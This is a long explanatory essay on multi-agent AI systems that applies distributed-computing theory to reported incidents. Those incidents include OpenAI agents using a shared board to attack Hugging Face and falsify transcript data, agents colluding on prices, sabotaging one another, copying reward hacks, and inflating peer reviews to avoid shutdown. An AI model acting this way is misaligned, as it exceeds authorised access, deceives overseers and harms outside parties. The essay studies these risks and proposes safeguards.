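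Suppose agents A and B share a task list on which "report.txt" has no owner. A reads the list and sees that the file is free, but B reads it too before A can add its name. Both then claim the file and start work. Checking the list first doesn't prevent this if another agent can act between the check and the claim. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the agents act.

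A race can also destroy finished work. Suppose a file contains the number 10, and A must add 3 while B must add 5. If both read the file before either changes it, A writes 13 and B then replaces it with 15. The total should be 18, but A's addition is lost. Agents are especially prone to this because they may reason for a long time between reading a file and changing it.

The usual remedy is to check and claim in a single step that nothing can interrupt. File systems generally refuse to create two files with the same name in the same folder, so if A and B both try to create "report.lock", only one succeeds. Putting the claimant's name in the filename would remove this protection, because "A_owns_report" and "B_owns_report" can both exist. OpenAI's message board did not enforce claims either, and the overwritten files and duplicated work there are what the theory would predict.

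Mieczkowski and colleagues observed the same problems in a controlled test. They gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming jobs, such as writing parts of a mathematics library. In one experiment they assigned the jobs in advance, and in the other the agents chose jobs themselves while exchanging messages. Agents that chose their own jobs edited the same file at the same time, replaced teammates' finished work and started jobs that depended on unfinished ones. Their teams had a median of 19 test failures, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs.

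Agents can share some kinds of information safely without locks. Meiklejohn discusses a theorem by Hellerstein and Alvaro that a program can reach a consistent result without coordination if and only if it adds information without ever having to withdraw a conclusion. For example, agents can add machine resets to a shared list in any order and still end up with the same list. Claiming ownership of a file does require coordination, because a second claim can conflict with the first.

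This distinction fits OpenAI's board well. Most entries shared information or asked questions, and these could accumulate without conflicting. Conflicts arose over things that only one agent could safely control at a time, such as a file or a queue. But the theorem guarantees only that all agents end up with the same information, which may be wrong.

### The part of a job that nobody can split

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, limits how much faster a group can finish a job. If a fraction $p$ of the work can be divided among $s$ workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the greatest possible speedup is

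$$S(s)=\frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and five of those hours cannot be divided. Twenty agents need at least $5+95/20=9.75$ hours, so they are about ten times as fast as one. With 1,200 agents the job still takes just over five hours. The table gives the greatest speedup for different jobs:

| Share of work that agents can divide | 5 agents | 100 agents | 1,200 agents | Any number |
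|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 4.17 | 16.81 | 19.69 | 20 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 9.17 | 9.93 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the tests by Mieczkowski and colleagues, teams with assigned jobs followed this pattern. They gained most when the jobs were independent and very little when most jobs depended on other jobs. On those highly sequential tasks, teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but were only 1.13 times as fast.

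Teams that organised themselves had a median speedup of 0.88, which means they were slower than one agent, while teams with assigned jobs reached 1.36. The self-organised teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that an agent could take over a job when a teammate was slow. In a typical round, their slowest agent finished 1.4 seconds later than average, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with assigned jobs.

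The comparison was somewhat unfair to the self-organised teams. The researchers had designed the tasks and knew which jobs depended on which, so they could give the other teams a good division of labour from the start. Nobody could have done this for OpenAI's agents, because nobody on the board knew how the scorer worked.

The agents' research on the scorer also had a part that they could not divide. They used each experiment's result to design the next, so more agents could suggest more ideas at every stage but could not start a later stage before an earlier one had finished. Amdahl's law describes how quickly a group finishes a job that one worker could also finish. Some of these experiments were impossible for a lone agent, however, so the law doesn't measure the main benefit of pooling discoveries.

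### Waiting for an agent that may have stopped

Groups often have to agree on a decision, such as whether to delete a file. Computer scientists call this consensus. The University of Rochester's lecture slides *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* list three requirements: every working process must eventually decide, all of them must decide the same thing, and at least one of them must have proposed it.

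*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982) proves that no fixed set of rules can guarantee agreement among processes if messages may take any length of time to arrive and even one process may fail. This is because the other processes can't tell whether a process has stopped or is just slow.

Suppose agents A, B and C vote on whether to keep a file. A votes to keep it, while B and C vote to delete it. If everyone waits for all three votes and C crashes before sending its vote, A and B wait forever. They could instead decide as soon as they have two votes, counting their own, and keep the file if there is a tie. But if A and C both hear from B first, A sees a tie and keeps the file, while C sees two votes to delete and deletes it.

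The proof shows that no cleverer rule avoids the problem. Take four possible sets of starting votes, each differing from the next by one vote:

1. keep, keep, keep
2. keep, keep, delete
3. keep, delete, delete
4. delete, delete, delete

The top row must end in "keep" and the bottom row in "delete", since nobody proposed anything else. If every row had only one possible result, the result would have to change between some two neighbouring rows. But neighbouring rows differ in only one agent's vote. If that agent stops before sending anything, the others receive the same messages in both rows and must reach the same decision. So in at least one row the result must depend on timing. Fischer and colleagues then showed that some pattern of delays can always keep the result undecided, even if every message eventually arrives.

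In practice, computers routinely reach consensus. The endless run of unlucky delays in the proof is unlikely, and consensus is possible if delays have a known limit. Some protocols also use random choices to make endless indecision vanishingly unlikely. Language models choose words partly at random too, but this doesn't protect a group from indecision in the same way unless the group uses the randomness suitably.

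Agents on OpenAI's board often relied on deadlines. When one agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, silence could have meant that the others agreed, were busy or had stopped running. Agent D faced the same uncertainty when it counted down before restoring its team's missing file. The file's owner was slow rather than gone, and luckily it approved. A longer wait would have reduced the risk of acting too soon, but no deadline could have eliminated it.

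### Members that send false messages

A process that sends wrong or inconsistent messages can do more damage than one that stops. Engineers call such behavior a Byzantine fault, after a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the puzzle, a commander must send an order to several lieutenants, but the commander or some of the lieutenants may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

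With two lieutenants, one traitor makes this impossible. Suppose lieutenant A receives the order "attack", but B says the order was "retreat". Either the commander sent different orders or B is lying, and A cannot tell which.

Adding a third lieutenant, C, solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order it received, and all of them follow the majority. If a loyal commander orders an attack and C lies about it, A still has two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat". If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants exchange honest reports, so they see the same set of orders and make the same choice.

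In general, a group of $n$ members can tolerate $f$ traitors only if

$$n \geq 3f+1$$

Four members can therefore tolerate one traitor, and 1,200 can tolerate 399, since 400 would require 1,201 members. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because a traitor can no longer misreport what someone else wrote. The signatures that some of OpenAI's agents adopted on 13 July were useful for the same reason, at least to readers that checked them.

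### Whether language-model agents reach agreement

The Byzantine bound shows only that suitable rules exist, and agents that improvise may not find them. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes an experiment in which 15 honest agents tried to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while saboteurs tried to prevent agreement. With 15 honest agents, a suitable algorithm can tolerate seven saboteurs. In one set of ten runs, the agents agreed seven times without saboteurs but only once with two.

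A simple filter raised agreement to nearly 100%, and it also helped when there were no saboteurs. If there might be one saboteur, each agent ignored the highest and lowest proposals. From 20, 22, 23, 25 and 49, for example, it would consider only 22, 23 and 25. With more possible saboteurs, it discarded more numbers at each end.

The saboteurs in this test didn't know about the filter and proposed the extreme numbers that it removes. A saboteur that proposed plausible numbers might have got past it. The method also needs values that agents can put in order, so it offers little help with a claim such as "the scorer reads our transcripts".

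Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that agents often failed to agree even when all of them were honest. In 600 runs, groups agreed on one of their starting numbers only 41.6% of the time. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16, and most failed groups ran out of time. Merely telling the larger of two models that traitors might exist reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

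The impossibility proof doesn't explain these failures, because every message arrived on time. With a rule such as "everyone adopts the lowest starting number", the agents would have agreed in a single round. They had no such rule and often failed to settle on one.

Both experiments used models far weaker than those OpenAI was testing, so their failure rates are a poor guide to the behaviour of the July agents. Stronger models might agree with each other much more often, but agreement still wouldn't be guaranteed unless they followed a procedure that ensures it.

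Agents can also agree on something false. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups running some small models became confident in false claims, and that who could talk to whom had little effect on what the group concluded. Consensus theory doesn't necessarily count this as a failure, because it requires only that a working member proposed the answer, not that the answer is true. The agents that wrongly agreed that OpenAI's scorer performed a particular check had reached a valid consensus by that standard.

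### Programs that fail together

The ability to tolerate 399 faulty agents helps only if no more than 399 fail at once. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 10% chance of mishandling a message. On average 120 will do so, and the chance that 400 or more do is practically zero. Now suppose instead that the agents are all copies of one model, and a flaw in its weights, the numbers that training produced, makes every copy mishandle one kind of message, which makes up a tenth of all messages. The average is still 120 failures per message, but one time in ten all 1,200 agents fail together. Voting cannot correct such an error because every agent makes it.

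Engineers learned from N-version programming, a method for making critical software more reliable, that shared failures weaken majority voting. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs, and they fail independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of each version's failures affect all three at once, the rate is about four times as high, 0.12%.

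Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

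Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes without copying. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers when limited precision hid a small difference. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and each of the shared faults that the researchers examined first involved students from both universities.

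Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already acknowledged in the original paper that they tested only one small problem, and that their results showed the method might be less reliable than its supporters assumed, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must almost never fail, no practical amount of testing can show that separate versions fail independently.

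Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if one model writes every version, the versions may vary less than the students' programs did, because copies of a model have the same training, while the students had different educations and experience.

Nearly all of OpenAI's agents ran on one model, so the number of agents was a poor measure of how many independent judgements they could make. They did not all fail in the same way, and a few vetoed proposals that others supported. But replacing a faulty agent with a fresh copy would not have removed a tendency that came from the model's weights, such as starting message boards.

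### Faults in what messages mean

Studies of failures in agent teams find many problems that have no close equivalent in conventional networks. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 150 records of agent teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure, then used their categories to label more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. The kinds fall into three groups:

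- The system's design is at fault, for example because an agent's role or task is unclear.
- Agents misunderstand, ignore or withhold information from one another.
- The team stops too early or checks its work badly.

In an April 2025 version of their study, Cemri and twelve co-authors attributed about 42% of failures to the design, 37% to problems between agents and 21% to poor checking. The models were much older than those OpenAI tested in 2026, so the proportions may have changed. The researchers also found that developers could organise teams of agents better, which suggests that better models are not the only way to reduce failures.

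*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of coordination failures in groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one, an agent's correct minority view disappeared after its peers criticised it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without detecting that the earlier ones had supplied no real evidence. In such cases, all the messages can arrive intact and in the right format, so a conventional check for damaged data would not detect the problem.

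These problems are hard to count because one failure may have several causes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows more than one label per case. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show whether problems such as ignored messages are also common in groups that succeed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In distributed-computing theory, a machine is faulty if it breaks the protocol, the rules its designers gave it in advance. OpenAI's agents improvised rules. No proof applied to those rules, and an agent that arrived late might not know them.

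Such a protocol can also depend on something that nobody recognises as part of it. In the Thoughtworks project that Edwards-Alexander describes, the engineers later had agents save their work to the shared repository less often, because the updates were overloading the system that built the software. The change cut off the steady flow of information that the agents had used to coordinate.

The theory also assumes that a message cannot persuade a working machine to adopt a different purpose. The Byzantine bound sets a maximum number of faulty members, and a limit is still needed in versions that let an attacker take over members while the system is running. Among language-model agents, a convincing post can create more faulty members. If an agent counts as faulty once it joins an attack outside its task, a group of 533 could tolerate 177 faulty agents. Over 90% of the 533 early users of OpenAI's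 board, or about 480, joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents in that example were faulty by OpenAI's standards but worked properly by the group's, since they shared findings, took assignments and helped with the common project. An agent that had warned a human would have been the group's "traitor". Byzantine protocols help a group reach agreement despite members that work against it, but they don't ensure that the group's owner would accept what it agrees on. A more reliable protocol could make a harmful group harder to disrupt.

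Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that natural language is more ambiguous than a fixed protocol and that agents can fail in less clearly defined ways than computers. They think these differences make the comparison more useful by showing where researchers need new theory. Their view is reasonable for race conditions and speed limits, where the old results transfer well. It is less reassuring about persuasion, because a proof that assumes a limited number of faulty members guarantees nothing once messages can push the group past that limit.

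### Ordinary precautions

Many of the practical lessons do not depend on whether the agents were a swarm. A company should treat any storage that several agents can read and write as a communication channel, whatever its intended purpose. If agents need to stay isolated, each one needs its own storage, or shared storage that it can read but not change. OpenAI's restrictions before the July tests did not isolate the agents, because they could still create folders whose names others could see.

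If agents need to work together, developers can give them a channel that people can monitor, with locks that the software enforces. Edwards-Alexander recommends keeping this channel separate from the code repository so that changes to one do not disrupt the other. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI plans to train its models against unauthorised instructions. This may help, but every copy of a model would share any gaps in the training, so it is safer to add limits that do not depend on the model's judgement.

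Security engineers call one such limit least privilege: each program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as it needs it. Separate logins also make it easier to see which agent did what and to shut one out without affecting the others. OpenAI adds that security controls should be independent of one another. Its package server had supplied agents with software, carried their messages and given them a route to the internet, so weaknesses in that one service undermined several kinds of isolation. Backup controls that rely on the same login or server can fail together, much like the students' programs.

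Companies also need records that the agents cannot change. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar argues that a separate system should keep these records and allow new entries but no edits, because "the subject of an audit cannot also control the audit log". Haldar considers this basic engineering and thinks ordinary network traffic monitoring would also have been useful.

Storing records outside the agents' machines is only part of the solution. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents could edit logs on their own machines but recognised that these were probably not the official record. OpenAI kept separate transcripts, but some entries were false because agents had interfered with the information before it reached the transcripts. A company therefore also needs to monitor agents from outside the machines they control, for example by recording network traffic independently and comparing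 it with the transcripts.

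## Whether agents that behave well alone behave well together

Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time, although they increasingly run them in groups. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns against relying on such tests, because "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Companies have been slow to act on this. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, reviewed the safety reports that accompany new models. As of August 2026, the only multi-agent tests in them were some basic tests of teamwork for Claude Opus 5 and one business game.

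Large numbers cause trouble even when agents have no contact. If an agent breaks a rule in one run out of 1,000, a developer who tests it 50 times will probably see nothing wrong. But among 1,200 isolated copies, the probability that at least one breaks the rule is

$$1-0.999^{1200}\approx 0.70$$

On average, only about one of the 1,200 would do so. The claim at issue is the stronger one that contact with other agents can make most of a group do something its members would hardly ever do alone.

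### How a small tendency can tip a group

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that two crowds with nearly identical members can behave very differently. His example can be adapted to a group of 100 agents. One breaks a rule whatever the others do, another does so once it sees one rule-breaker, a third once it sees two, and so on up to the last, which waits for 99. The first agent sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and eventually all 100 break the rule. If the second agent instead waits for two rule-breakers, the first breaks the rule and nobody follows. A developer who tested every agent alone would find one rule-breaker in 100 in both groups.

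Copies of one model differ less than the members of a crowd, but they can still tip if they all have the same tendency to follow a majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of 20 to 500 agents that chose between two opinions. For all three models tested, an S-shaped curve fitted the results, which in its standard form is

$$P=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\tanh(\beta m+h)\right]$$

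$P$ is the probability that an agent adopts an opinion, and $m$ is the share of the group that holds it minus the share that doesn't. $\beta$ is the pull of the majority, and $h$ is the agent's own leaning. In larger groups, the pull of the majority stayed the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own leanings had less influence.

Suppose the same curve describes whether agents break a rule, with $\beta=2$ and $h=-0.2$, so each leans slightly against breaking it. If half the group starts out breaking the rule, the share falls to 40% in the next round, then 23%, and settles at about 1%. If 70% start out breaking it, the share rises to 77%, then 85%, and settles above 96%. The same agents end up nearly all obeying the rule if fewer than about 60% start out breaking it, and nearly all breaking it if more do. The study measured opinions, though, and agents may be slower to copy an attack than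 an opinion.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of agents can also fail in ways that don't involve copying. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), the most widely used survey of the subject, sorts failures by what the agents want. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but get in each other's way, like two people who step to the same side to let each other pass. In conflict, agents pursue different goals and harm one another, or everyone, by doing so. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, for instance between companies that are supposed to compete. OpenAI's message board was collusion in this sense, since the company had meant its agents to work separately.

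Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents provide an example of each:

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things | Four agents choose the worse job candidate because decisive facts stay with single members |
| Network effects | Connections between agents let errors spread | A false belief about the scorer reaches most of the board |
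| Selection pressures | Some behaviour survives because it pays | Training rewards agents that used improvised channels |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions feed on one another | Hundreds of agents join an attack within hours |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't tell whom to rely on | An agent acts on a signed message without checking the signature |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Agents learn how the scorer starts, which none could have found out alone |
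| Multi-agent security | Contact gives attackers new openings | One agent posts stolen logins and others use them |

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers the possibility of an extreme form of emergent agency, in which many limited agents together achieve general ability, meaning competence at most kinds of intellectual work, before any single model does. Suppose one agent can search the chemical literature, another can plan experiments and a third can operate laboratory equipment. Testing each agent separately might reveal no danger, yet together they could make something dangerous that none could make alone. A rule that applied only to models above a certain capability score would not cover them.

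OpenAI's agents are a weak example of this, because each was already a capable hacker with broad knowledge. They gained more from pooling discoveries and passing work on than from combining different skills. The idea applies better to markets where companies hire one another's specialised agents.

### Queues, prices and a contested program

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments include examples of all three kinds of failure. In the miscoordination example, agents had to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate outside it. Each wrote a program that repeatedly requested a turn, as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Frequent requests are a sensible tactic for one agent using an idle machine, but when every agent makes them, hardly any agent gets a turn.

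Agents can also fail to cooperate when cooperating wouldn't disadvantage them. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, point out that helping a colleague often takes almost no effort, as when one worker shares a document with another. They built a game in which agents lost nothing by helping and were instructed to help, but some models still failed to cooperate. *CooperBench* (2026) reports a "curse of coordination" among programming agents, which did much worse together than one agent with the same total workload.

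Anthropic tested collusion with a standard pricing game. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which they bought for 10 a unit, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Competition should push the price down towards 10. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share 90 customers equally. Each earns 150, but a seller that cuts its price to 14 could take all the customers and earn 360. The others then have to cut their prices too.

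The agents began to collude almost at once when they had a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed the channel, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Copies of one model may work out the same price from the same information, so matching prices alone don't prove an agreement, but customers pay too much either way. Testing a single seller could not have detected the problem, because it would have had no competitors to match.

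To study conflict, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same Python program and asked each to convert it into a different language, without telling it about the others. Over four hours, the agents took one another's interference for deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts, stopped one another's programs and planted malicious code. All the models Anthropic tested behaved this way at first, but the conflicts ended differently. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled.

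Agents behaved badly in reaching some of the truces. Some Mythos agents won by force, then undid what they had done. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest for the fastest version of the program, and the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. Other groups apologised, cleaned up and asked a human to decide, which is probably what most users would have wanted.

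The instructions caused this conflict, because no three agents could have carried them all out. But each instruction was harmless by itself, and an agent working alone would have had no other agent to sabotage.

### The same model alone and in a group

To tell how much a group changes its members, researchers have to compare the same model alone and in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made this comparison in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

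Some agents worked alone, while others could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code that passed the tests as accepted. These are some of the results, mainly for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---:|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 6% |
| An empty record and a sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
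| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |

Being on a team had no effect by itself. The rise from 7% to 94% overstates the influence of peers, because much of it came from the sentence about acceptance, which involved no other agent. Among agents that had read that sentence, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

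An accepted cheat shows an agent both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Vaid separated these effects by changing only the label on the cheat. Agents copied it much more often when the record accepted it, so permission mattered. But 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, so the example probably mattered too. All 84 agents repeated the cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 did when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Much of what looks like peer pressure may therefore be a tendency to reuse anything that has worked.

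Cheating also spread through larger groups. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Vaid planted one cheat and 64 honest agents in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% of the remaining agents to 30% within three rounds. The initial 11% is about 21 agents, but only six could see the planted cheat at first, so much of the early cheating must have started elsewhere. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

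Good examples can also spread. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 cheated after one honest agent posted a warning, and two cheated after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted into the record, with 82% of agents still cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The spread of cheating is therefore common but not inevitable, and it depends on the model.

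Dividing up a job can cause harm without any copying. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which they acted as a consultancy or a software company. The teams were better at achieving business goals but followed developers' standards of behaviour less closely. For example, if a lender wants higher profits, one agent might identify the customers who pay the most interest and another might write advertisements for them, while neither has the job of asking whether these people can afford the loans. In the transcripts, Shen and colleagues found agents that reasoned about their own narrow part of a problem and dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole problem. Agents that behaved well also failed to correct those that didn't.

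Adding a supervisor agent may not solve the problem. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven models and found that agents may inflate their reviews of other agents if they think a poor review could lead to a shutdown.

### Peers and permission in the Hugging Face attack

Both copying and permission appear in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because its peers were doing it.

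It is harder to tell how much the peers' example contributed. Most agents joined only after another had posted a working method, so they had both the method and the example. Nearly all seem to have wanted information about the scorer, and far fewer mentioned helping others. This suggests that the method and the prospect of useful information mattered at least as much as a wish to belong. An agent that gave a reason such as "peers doing it" may also have been excusing a choice it would have made anyway.

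The agent's attack after another agent wrote "GO" is a clearer case of influence, because the message seemed to permit the attack but gave the agent no new method.

Agents also have trouble judging factual claims from others. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four simulated scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and did not warn the agent that any of them might be unreliable. The agent could have found the liar by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' decisions fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Comparing reports would not have exposed the GO message, because it was an order rather than a factual claim, and the agent needed to know who was entitled to give it.

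Few agents corrected the others. When an agent asked the board whether it should email a researcher, a single veto stopped it, which fits Vaid's result on warnings. No similar objection stopped the attack. The handful of agents that considered telling a human either gave reasons not to, such as "That's not my task" (the investigators' paraphrase), or saw no easy way to do it. Agents in Shen and colleagues' teams similarly noticed a problem and treated it as somebody else's job.

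Similar behaviour has occurred with another company's model, so it is not limited to one company's training. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this case less serious than OpenAI's.

### Whether the agents would have cheated alone

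All this evidence is consistent with a simpler explanation, in which the board mattered little. OpenAI had trained a very persistent model, switched off some of its safeguards and given it tasks it could not solve. Such a model might have broken the rules even when working alone.

OpenAI's review of its training runs strongly supports this explanation. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time directly. Neither needed help. On 13 May, nearly two months before the attack, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face login that somebody had exposed online. OpenAI does not mention any message from another agent that prompted this.

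*How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) gives a three-part explanation: the models ran without guardrails, they are gullible, and they cheat for rewards. The first and third would apply equally to a lone agent. But gullibility matters mainly when somebody is sending messages, so Krishnan's explanation still depends partly on the group.

Anderson also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents there were not a random sample. The attack may have spread so fast because the board had gathered the agents most willing to join. Anderson thinks this selection could become more dangerous, because agents with the most ambitious goals will be the ones that get stuck and look for help, and the groups they form will tend to share those goals. Anderson concedes that the evidence from the incident is mixed, since the agents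 stayed focused on passing a test.

Vaid's experiments are evidence against the general form of the simpler explanation. The agents in those experiments also faced a test that no honest solution could pass, yet only 7% of Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. But Luna was not trained to be as persistent as OpenAI's internal model, and writing dishonest code is much less extreme than attacking a company.

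To settle the question for an attack like the one in July, researchers would need a control group of isolated agents. These would have the same model, tasks, budgets and safeguards, and each would have its own copy of the flawed server, with no trace of any other agent. A harmless replica would stand in for the outside company. Researchers would also need solvable tasks, to separate the effect of contact from the effect of frustration:

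| | Isolated agents | Agents with a shared board |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable task | Usual rate of rule-breaking | Effect of contact |
| Impossible task | Effect of frustration | Effect of both together |

Suppose 90% of agents with a board attacked the replica. If 80% of isolated agents with impossible tasks also attacked it, the board would explain little of the behavior, but if only 5% did, it would explain most of it. Another set of isolated agents should receive the technical discoveries from the board without any sign that other agents were using them. If these agents attacked as often as those with the board, the board's effect came from the methods it shared rather than from the peers' example.

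OpenAI's published records are not enough to fill in this table, because they don't include the number of agents that tried to attack outside systems on their own without ever joining the board.

### What group-level tests would measure

A test of a group should start from the rate at which isolated copies break a rule, since many copies will produce some rule-breaking anyway. Researchers could then measure:

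- how that rate changes as more peers break the rule, and whether it suddenly jumps;
- whether one warning or veto brings the others back;
- how often agents obey orders from a source with no authority;
- whether any agent reports a problem to a human;
- how long the behaviour lasts after the original offenders have gone.

Some of these measurements need only one live agent. Researchers can write the other agents' messages in advance, as Vaid did with some of the records, and change one detail at a time. This takes few resources and shows clearly what the agent responds to, but it cannot show what a live group will invent. Nobody would have thought to script the experiments on the scorer, for example, or the false idea that made them seem necessary. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund work on such larger questions, including which patterns of contact make networks fragile and how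 to prevent many agents from failing together.

Training that improves an agent's score on one measure can worsen its score on another. OpenAI's planned training against unauthorised instructions should make a false GO less effective. But Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a game with competing businesses after Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents and to do business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. A test that measured only resistance to manipulation would not have detected the behaviour.

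Results may not carry over from one task to another, either. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 30% on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next. The mixture of agents can matter as much as the task, and a developer may not know that mixture in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, deals with agents that work across organisational boundaries. No company controls all the agents in such a system, so a company that tests its own can only guess which others they will meet.

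## Loss of control or ordinary operation of software

A group of agents can behave badly and still be under control if someone notices in time and can stop it. Observers disagree about whether OpenAI met that condition during the July 2026 attack, and the company's own description of the attack has changed. In the title of its first announcement, OpenAI called it a "security incident during model evaluation". Five weeks later, the company called it a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

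Whether a program is ordinary and whether anyone can direct or stop it are separate questions. People who think the agents were ordinary programs tend to reject talk of lost control because the phrase sounds like it describes something new, rather than a failure any software could have.

### What the definitions require

The strictest definition of loss of control in common use comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science, published in February. It applies the term only when AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The report concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a fuller version, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and adopts it because it limits the term to catastrophes. For example,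 if people could remove a program only by switching off much of the internet, regaining control would be possible but extremely costly.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes its definition, which covers the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes, but it doesn't require any of them or require the loss to be permanent.

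OpenAI does not define "loss of control" in its account of the July incident. It calls the agents' conduct "dangerous actions that no human directed", but describes "real loss of control" as something that more capable models could allow. It seems to regard the incident as a warning of loss of control rather than an example of it.

| | Safety report | EU code | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
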